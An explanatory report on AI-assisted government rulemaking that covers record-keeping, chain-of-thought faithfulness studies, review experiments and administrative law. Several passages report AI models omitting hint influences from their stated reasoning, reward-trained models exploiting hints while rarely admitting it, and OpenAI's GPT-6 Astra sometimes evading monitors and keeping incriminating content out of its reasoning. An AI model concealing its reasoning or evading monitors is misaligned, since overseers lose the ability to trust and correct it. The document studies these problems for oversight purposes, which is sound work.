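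Software should save the prompts, outputs, model versions and times automatically, because people forget these details and a model asked to summarise them may get them wrong. The official herself should write down the rule's purpose and her reasons for rejecting alternatives and approving the rule. If she can't explain why she preferred last month's income to an average, she has found a problem with the rule, and a model could easily hide that problem by supplying a reason for her.

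AI can still help find material that a person then checks. For six of the companies, Stanford CRFM used an AI agent to look for public information its researchers might have missed, and disclosed this alongside the results.

Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to be tamper-evident, which means that later changes leave a trace. One common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the text:

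fingerprint of entry 5 = hash(text of entry 5 + fingerprint of entry 4)

A "hash" is a calculation whose result, the fingerprint, changes completely if even one letter of the text changes. If someone secretly rewords the prompt in entry 4 after a complaint, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one will no longer match. Someone determined to hide the change could recalculate them all, so the office should regularly send its latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as a state auditor. Fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, so the auditor should still pick a few entries and ask the people named in them what they did.

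## Can an AI system explain the rules it writes and the decisions it makes?

A language model can usually write a sensible argument for a rule it has drafted. Its account of how it arrived at the rule is much less reliable, and a reader often can't tell from the text whether the account is true.

The invented heating grant rule counts only a household's income last month. Suppose the official asks the model why and gets the answer that last month's income is the best guide to what a family can spend on heating now. She can judge this argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, for example by looking up how much claimants' incomes vary over a winter or asking a caseworker what happens to seasonal workers. If the argument holds up, the office can adopt it as its own reason for the rule.

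Even if the reply is a good argument for the rule, it may be a false account of why the system wrote it. The prompt also asked for a rule that a clerk could apply in five minutes, and one payslip is quicker to check than three. If that requirement led to the one-month rule, the official would want to know, because she might be willing to allow clerks ten minutes.

Unfaithful explanations can do more damage when a model decides individual cases. Suppose a model flags a lodger's claim for investigation, with the explanation that his rent is high for the area. An investigator may check the rent and find that it is high. If the model would have flagged him at any rent because he is a lodger, her check has missed the real reason, and the model will keep flagging lodgers.

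### Planting a hint

Many newer models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. It looks like just the record an overseer would want, because the model writes it before the answer and nobody has to ask for it. Researchers test whether it is faithful by planting an influence they know about:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
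2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they conclude that the hint caused the switch.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score covers only the cases where the hint worked:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts how Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalise it. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered models' written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that their answers didn't always depend on the written steps.

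The best-known hint test appears in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic published in 2025. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions, many at graduate level, and six kinds of hint written into the prompt. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

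Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judged whether it depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase matching and the panel |
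|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Someone got this answer by unauthorised access" | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two figures for the professor are probably far apart because a chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion and then present the answer as the result of independent work. Phrase matching counts that as honest, while a judge looking for dependence on the opinion may not. An overseer who searches a model's reasoning for improper influences could therefore find one mentioned without learning that it determined the answer. Young did not have people label a sample of cases, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate.

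Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. The sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how often this happened. Models switched to the target in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs. If 186 of the 650 cases with the "earlier conversation" hint were also chance switches, and models mentioned the hint in none of them, excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate for that hint only from 35.5% to about 50%.

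By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models were least likely to acknowledge hints that put social pressure on them. These are also the hints most likely to come up in ordinary office work. An official drafting a rule with a model is much more likely to mention her director's opinion or paste in an earlier draft than to supply a stolen answer key. Judge McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was trying to please Fox in the humanities grants case. If it was, its written rationales did not mention it.

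### How far to trust the numbers

The rates depend heavily on the test. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name. He gives as likely reasons that his hints were more explicit, that the supplier may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. One hint even told the model to use the stolen answer, which makes it less surprising that models mentioned it. A customer can therefore learn very little from a supplier's advertised faithfulness rate of 90% unless the supplier also publishes the hints and the judging method.

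A model's size and the length of its explanation are both poor guides to whether the explanation is faithful. Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness. Anthropic's researchers had found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, but Young found no consistent pattern across models. Officials therefore have no good reason to trust an explanation more because it is long.

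All these tests use questions with a single right answer, but the choice between one month's income and a three-month average has none. Real prompts also don't usually contain planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) leaves hints out and looks for contradictions instead. For example, a researcher might ask whether one rule is stricter than another, then ask whether the second is stricter than the first. If the model answers "yes" both times, with a different argument for each, the arguments can't both reflect a real comparison. The study found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions too, though models that write long chains of thought generally did better.

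*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a more basic objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of faithfulness. A failure is still informative, because if a hint changed the answer and the stated reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning omits something important, whatever was happening inside the model.

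A chain of thought is therefore more useful for raising suspicions than for settling them. If a model's reasoning about a claim dwells on the claimant being a lodger, the office has good grounds to investigate the model, but it learns much less if the reasoning never mentions lodgers. According to Young, Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't perfectly reflect how the model works.

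### What the clerk sees

Many people who deal with an AI system see only its final answer, not its chain of thought. In Young's results, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the 12 models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers, based on a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. That may be too strong, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question has little room for it. Either way, the practical problem is the same for a benefits office whose clerks see a mark on a claim with one line of reasons next to it. If a claimant complains, the chain of thought may contain the only trace of what went wrong, so the office should save it if the supplier makes it available.

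Asking a model afterwards why it made a decision is a poor substitute for a record made at the time. A caseworker who refused a claim in March may remember something about it in June, but a language model asked in June has only the text it is given, so it writes a new account of what probably happened.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. The decrease appeared for most output lengths.

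According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

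That last result is encouraging, but it's harder to interpret than it looks. If the flags depend partly on what the model writes in its chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less will be flagged less often even if it behaves no better. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already put their names to a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a design in which a model passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. Experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They said the design didn't necessarily make Astra's own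 reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

Newer models aren't always worse in this respect. In Young's tests, the newer DeepSeek model acknowledged hints more often than the older one, and so did the newer of two Qwen models. These tests measured something different from OpenAI's, so they don't contradict its findings, but they suggest that the decline in Astra isn't an inevitable result of progress. A public office that upgrades to a better model could get either a more faithful or a less faithful account of the model's reasoning, and it would have to test the new model to find out which.

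### Rules that people can read

An office can avoid many of these problems by using the model to write a rule but not to make decisions under it. If clerks or ordinary software apply the heating grant rule, the office can state in a refusal letter that the household earned $2,600 last month and that the limit is $2,400. That explanation is faithful because the written rule produced the refusal. The office still has to justify the limit, but it no longer needs the model to explain each case.

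Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model turns a question into a short computer program and other software runs it to get the answer. Anyone who can read the program can see how it produces the answer. The four-line list that predicts re-arrest in Broward County is readable in the same way.

A readable rule can still be wrong, and it doesn't explain how the system produced it. GPT-4o's outline of Georgia's work requirement was easy to read but exempted too many carers. Young also points out that Faithful CoT doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be turned into a program. A program can check whether income is below $2,400, but it can't read a claimant's letter and decide whether her account of a family breakdown is believable. If the office has a language model read the letter and tick a box marked "credible", the final rule is readable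 but doesn't explain how the model made that difficult judgment.

### Working out a rule from behaviour

When a model decides cases by a standard nobody wrote down, researchers can try to extract a readable rule from its behaviour. They search for a simple rule that reproduces its past decisions, then test that rule on cases they didn't use in the search.

Suppose the benefits office does this with the model that marks claims for investigation. The search produces the rule "mark lodgers who moved in the last six months". The office tries it on 1,000 new claims, of which the model marks 50. The extracted rule marks 40, and 30 of these are claims that the model also marked. It therefore disagrees with the model about 20 claims that it missed and 10 that it marked wrongly:

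agreement = (1,000 − 20 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 97%

A rule that marked nobody would agree with the model on 950 of the 1,000 claims, or 95%, so 97% agreement is only a small improvement. The extracted rule doesn't cover 20 of the 50 people the model marked, which leaves the office with no explanation for 40% of them. Anyone who publishes a figure like 97% should also publish the share of marked cases that the rule gets right.

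Even a rule that matches all of the system's decisions might not be the reason for them. If lodgers' claims often have incomplete addresses, "mark lodgers" and "mark incomplete addresses" will pick out many of the same people. More past cases of the same kind won't show which rule the system follows. To find out, the office has to complete the address on a lodger's claim and run the claim again. If the system no longer marks it, the incomplete address contributed to the original decision.

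The same method can test a model's own explanations. If the model's stated reason for marking a claim is a missing rent receipt, the office can add the receipt and see whether the mark goes away. If the mark stays, the explanation was at best incomplete, though not necessarily false. The claim may have two faults that are each enough to get it marked, so that fixing only one changes nothing. To check for this, the office would have to fix each fault separately and then both together.

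People can run this kind of test without seeing inside the model or trusting what it writes about itself, but they have to think of the right fact to change. For example, they won't test the effect of incomplete addresses unless they suspect that incomplete addresses matter.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, which researchers can examine directly. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from these numbers. If a probe can predict whether a claimant is a lodger, that information is available to the model at that point, even if it doesn't appear in the model's chain of thought. Young cites research that looked inside models for information, absent from their chains of thought, about whether their answers were correct. He takes it to suggest that inspecting a model's internals could reveal gaps that reading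 its reasoning would miss.

But a model may hold information that it doesn't use. It has to process the word "lodger" to read the claim, so a successful probe doesn't show that lodging affected the decision. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether the decision changed. They would also need access to the model's inner workings, which a benefits office renting a model from a large company normally doesn't have. The results would be statements about numbers, which somebody would have to translate before a claimant could use them in an appeal.

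Inspection is therefore mainly a tool for developers and outside auditors they give access to. For an office, rerunning cases with one fact changed takes fewer resources and is more directly useful.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) includes a norm that Claude should not "lie about itself or its reasoning". Claude may explore ideas freely in its chain of thought, but its final behaviour should not contradict its completed reasoning, and the visible reasoning should "reflect the true, underlying reasoning that drives its final behavior". Anthropic also asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately, which helps because others can check the predictions.

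These are norms against deception more than duties to explain. Claude may refuse a task without giving its reasons, as long as it makes clear that it is refusing. If a business asks Claude to keep instructions confidential, Claude should acknowledge that they exist but not reveal them. Suppose a benefits office put its standard for suspicious claims into confidential instructions and let claimants ask Claude questions. A claimant could learn that a hidden standard existed without learning what it was. Claude would have followed Anthropic's norms, and the office would be at fault for keeping its standard secret.

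Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment in Claude over giving it strict rules, because rules fail in situations their makers didn't foresee. It concedes that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". This tradeoff seems reasonable for an assistant that answers every kind of question, but less so for a system that decides benefits claims, where people in the same position should get the same result and be able to see why.

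OpenAI describes keeping chains of thought monitorable as a core goal of its research. Its report on Astra is evidence that a company can have this goal and still release a model that is less monitorable than the last one. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the result, since outsiders could not easily have measured it.

Publishing a norm doesn't make a model follow it. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and that Claude may be unsure whether its reports about itself reflect what is happening inside it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% on the hint test would be a poor result by the constitution's standard, but Anthropic ran the test before it published the current text, so it isn't a fair test of compliance. A fair test would repeat the experiment on current Claude models, with hints from the settings where people use those models. The judging would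 cost little, since Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 assess all 10,276 cases.

Training can also work against these norms. According to Young, Anthropic's researchers found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, the models mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases. A scoring system based only on the final answer doesn't reward a model for disclosing how it reached that answer. The problem could spread to later models, because Claude helps Anthropic produce their training material, including rankings of possible responses.

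### People make up reasons too

Defenders of AI systems can fairly reply that people also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. A caseworker who dislikes a claimant's manner may refuse his claim and then cite a missing document, perhaps without noticing that the document wasn't her real reason. If institutions accept such officials, it seems unfair to require an AI system's explanations of its own decisions to be perfectly accurate.

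But institutions don't rely only on the caseworker's word. They make officials write down their reasons at the time of the decision, bar them from deciding cases in which they have an interest, let claimants appeal to somebody else, and sometimes question officials under oath, none of which requires knowing what the caseworker was actually thinking.

Some of these safeguards work poorly for AI systems. Having to write reasons puts some pressure on a caseworker, because it takes time and she may have to defend them in person. A model can produce a fluent paragraph for each of 10,000 claims in an afternoon and will never have to face a claimant. Rules on conflicts of interest work because people know roughly what tempts officials, such as money or family. Few people would have guessed that telling a model it had given the same answer before might affect its answer. Lawyers can still question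 the people around the model under oath, but those people may not know, as Fox did not, how it interpreted their instructions.

An appeal still works for a model's decision if a different person or system hears it. Running the claim through the same model again is a weak check, because a model that is biased against lodgers will probably be biased the second time. Its bias also affects every lodger in the state, whereas a biased caseworker affects only the lodgers whose files she handles.

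However, an office can test a model in ways it could never test a caseworker. It can have the model decide the same claim again, with no memory of the first decision and only the word "lodger" changed to "tenant", and repeat this a thousand times overnight. If the office has kept the prompt, the past claims and access to the same version of the model, it can find out more about what influences the model than it will ever know about what influences its own staff.

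## Do explanations help human reviewers catch errors?

Even a faithful explanation helps a reviewer only if she uses it to notice mistakes. In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept a machine's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations helped people catch errors mainly when checking the explanation was much quicker than redoing the task. In most of this research, people checked single predictions or answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about how officials review drafted rules.

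### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The simplest formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

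People who saw this formula were better at guessing what price the model would give. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because of the extra bathrooms. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. The result held in a repeat of the experiment with prices closer to the US average.

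The researchers suspected that the figures had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, everyone wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any measurable harm. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula made no clear difference.

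Readable rules can still be useful for oversight. The researchers themselves used the formula to work out which apartments the model would misprice. They could study it at leisure, while the participants, whom it didn't help, had to price one apartment after another. An official deciding whether to adopt the four-line re-arrest list also has time to study it, but a judge with a full courtroom is closer to the participants' position.

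### More agreement, right or wrong

Many earlier studies found that people did better when an AI's advice came with an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right on their own and about 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87%.

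Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. People who got help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On beer reviews, participants with AI help were 89% accurate without explanations and 88% with the standard kind. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

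The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones people rarely made, so they may have been easy to spot.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference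 to either result.

Whether people were better at the task than the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they were 69% accurate, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, losing more than 100 lawyers could weaken the Department of Transportation's review of AI drafts more than any explanation from Gemini could strengthen it.

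Most of these experiments predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People working with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). But this time people gained more over working alone when the AI provided an explanation.

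That finding is a reason to be less pessimistic about explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors. If an AI is usually right, explanations can raise people's scores just by making them accept more of its advice. The researchers call the finding exploratory, and they didn't adjust for the number of factors they tested. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

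### A path through a wall

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where explanations did help people catch errors. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

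In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path didn't measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze that size.

The format of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. When the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, people never accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), a study with 1,000 participants, similarly found that people worked through a model by hand less accurately when it took more operations.

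Money also made people more careful. They accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A simple formula shows why:

value of checking = chance that the advice is wrong × what the reviewer gains by catching the error

If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and up to 0.2 cents at the lower. A clerk with a long queue may gain nothing by catching an error, even one that seriously harms the claimant. Catching it may even leave her worse off if, as with the housing department's SweetREX tool, only staff who disagree have to give reasons.

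The mazes were easier to check than official work in one important way. A wrong path always had to cross a wall, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for a bad rule with no visible flaw.

### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) tested explanations much more like those an official would get. In their study, 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

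| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The gap between the two narrowed by about six points, but that could be chance. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what an overseer would want. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers by almost nine points.

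Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor links, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. A reviewer who stops asking questions is a problem for oversight even if she judges the current case correctly.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Contradictions helped people catch errors, but most people still accepted answers they could have rejected by reading the explanation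 carefully. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When a wrong answer came with links but no explanation, people opened a link 28% of the time. If they changed their minds in just over a third of those cases, that could account for the entire ten-point fall in agreement. But 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no links, so some people treat a link as a sign of quality whether or not they open it. That sign is reliable only if the links lead to real, relevant pages. The researchers found that theirs did, unlike some of the citations in Alaska's draft policy on phones.

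### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. On this account, an explanation helps when using it to check the advice takes less effort than redoing the work without it. This fits most of the results. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could save them little time. The apartment formula showed how the model had arrived at a price, but people still had to know what a third bathroom is worth. Links gave Kim's participants a quick way to look up an answer they couldn't have worked out.

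The account is weaker on why explanations sometimes make people accept more wrong answers. If an explanation is too much trouble to check, people should ignore it and do no worse than they would without it, which is roughly what happened with the written maze directions. Some explanations probably mislead people because a fluent paragraph, unlike a list of turns, can persuade a reader who never checks it.

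The heating grant office can use this account to decide which explanations to ask for. Suppose the model cites page 212 of the staff manual for the age limit of 5. The policy officer can open that page in a minute, whereas searching a thousand-page manual could take her all afternoon. A page reference is therefore far more useful to her than a reference to "the manual", which barely helps. But she can only use the page to confirm the age limit, and she won't learn from it that the model never received the chapter on medical conditions.

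Calculations are also quick to check if the model shows the steps. Suppose it estimates that raising the income limit from $2,400 to $2,600 would cost $360,000 a year, because 600 more households would each receive $600. The officer can confirm the multiplication in seconds, but to check the number of households she needs the income data and the program that counted them, so the office should attach both.

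A model's claim that its rule fits every precedent is hard for a reviewer to check. If an office has 400 past appeal decisions and each takes 15 minutes to read, checking them all would take her 100 hours, as long as it would without the model's claim. If the model lists five decisions that agree with the rule, she can read them in 75 minutes, but it may have picked the five that fit best.

She should instead ask for the decisions that fit worst. A single real conflict disproves the claim, and she can confirm it in 15 minutes. If the model finds no conflicts, that proves much less, because it may have missed some. The office could also have a different model search, or ask a lawyer who represents claimants, since he has good reason to search thoroughly.

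### Twelve minutes per rule

Even a good explanation is useless to a reviewer who has no time to read it. DOGE's proposal for reviewing federal regulations allowed 12 minutes per rule and 0.01 seconds per comment. For 200,000 rules, the total is

200,000 × 12 minutes = 40,000 hours

or about 20 people working for a year. Suppose all 12 minutes went to a human reader. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, she could get through 2,880 words, with no time left to look up the law that the rule is supposed to carry out.

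A lawyer might need four hours to read a rule, find the relevant statute, check the AI's reason for deletion and write a short note. At that rate the review would take 800,000 hours, or about 800 lawyers working full time for the six months or so that DOGE allowed. Many rules are short or plainly obsolete, so four hours is probably too high as an average. But even if nine rules in ten took only 12 minutes and the rest took four hours each, the total would be 116,000 hours, nearly three times the hours DOGE allowed.

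The figure of 0.01 seconds per comment is too low to include human reading. At that rate, 100,000 comments take about 17 minutes. A person needs about 38 seconds to read a 150-word comment, so reading all 100,000 would take more than 1,000 hours.

Staff could read a random 1,000 of the comments in under 11 hours and get a good estimate of how often the software misfiles them. But the sample would probably miss a rare, important comment. If one engineer writes that a valve the rule requires will fail in cold weather, the sample has only a 1% chance of including her letter. Staff should therefore also read the comments that look least like the others. The warning in the apartment experiment similarly drew attention to an unusual layout.

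### When professionals review

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested professionals rather than paid volunteers. In their study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

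The researchers compared two AIs, not explained and unexplained advice, so their results don't show what an explanation would have done. An explanation of a single case probably wouldn't have helped much, because one rejected application can't reveal that an AI favours men. The reviewer would have to compare many applications, which takes far more work than deciding the one in front of her. A bank could do the comparison and show her how often the AI recommends men and women with similar finances.

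### Does a human in the loop make things worse?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

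He argues that these policies make it acceptable to use a flawed algorithm because a person is supposed to correct it, even though most research suggests that people can't reliably do this checking. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if they provide "meaningful human review". If the reviewers seldom catch a false match, the requirement mostly makes the system look safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

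Green would replace this with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human review it plans will work. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. He thinks governments should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human reviewer.

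An article in The Parliament Magazine is more hopeful about human review and calls for the EU's AI Act to require tests of it. It acknowledges that people are often poor supervisors, and describes an experiment in which they didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But it also gives examples of success, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses. An agency that tells reviewers about this bias still has to measure how many errors they catch to learn whether they can resist it.

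The two positions are closer than they look, since Green also wants evidence that review works. He is right that an untested reviewer can be worse than none if her presence persuades an agency to adopt a bad system. But in the experiments, a warning, a blue line or an estimate made in advance changed how well people caught errors. Poor review therefore results partly from how organisations set up the task, which they can change.

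### Designing and testing a review

A reviewer should form her own view before she sees the machine's. Doing this for every case would defeat the purpose of using a machine, but it is practical for a drafted rule. Before opening the heating grant draft, the policy officer could list the kinds of people who are vulnerable to cold. She would probably include people who are ill, and then notice that the rule leaves them out.

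Making reviewers think harder has drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried this with methods such as making people wait to see the AI's explanation. People accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its correct advice. They performed best in the versions of the task that they liked and trusted least, so an office shouldn't judge its review process by whether staff enjoy it.

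The office should also show reviewers the case against the machine's answer. Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. For a draft rule, the case against might include the three drafts that averaged income over three months and an example of a seasonal worker who would lose her grant.

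To find out whether any of this works, the office can plant errors. Suppose it adds 40 deliberately wrong recommendations to a batch of claims, and its reviewers catch 26:

catch rate = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors = 26 ÷ 40 = 65%

If the model also made 50 real mistakes in the batch that were about as hard to spot, the reviewers probably missed 17 or 18 of them. Forty planted errors is a small sample, so the true catch rate could be from about 50% to 80%. The office should also count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, and the office must remove them before they affect anybody's claim.

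Reviewers also need enough time per case, credit for finding mistakes, and the authority to depart from the machine's advice. McDonald lacked that authority at the National Endowment for the Humanities. The office should decide in advance what share of errors reviewers must catch and what it will do if they fall short. If it would carry on as before, the test will only add to the false security that Green describes.

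An agency could test the oversight hypothesis the same way, by giving two groups of officials the flawed heating grant rule and giving only one group the rule's record. None of the experiments described here tested officials on a drafted rule like this. An experiment with a few hundred officials would probably cost much less than a year of wrong refusals.

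## What must a public agency explain when AI helped to write a regulation?

When a US federal agency issues a regulation, it must publish the text, the evidence behind it and its reasons for choosing that rule over others. No general federal law expressly requires the agency to disclose that AI drafted the regulation or suggested its contents, and lawyers disagree about whether the existing duties require this disclosure. As of October 2026, no court appears to have decided whether using AI can make a regulation unlawful. The ruling on the humanities grants concerned the cancellation of grants, not a regulation.

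### What an agency owes for any regulation

Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in 1946. For most regulations it requires a process known as notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes the proposed rule, its legal authority for making it, and the data and reasoning behind it.
2. Anyone may send comments.
3. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule. It states the facts it relied on, answers the major criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives.
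4. Someone the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside.

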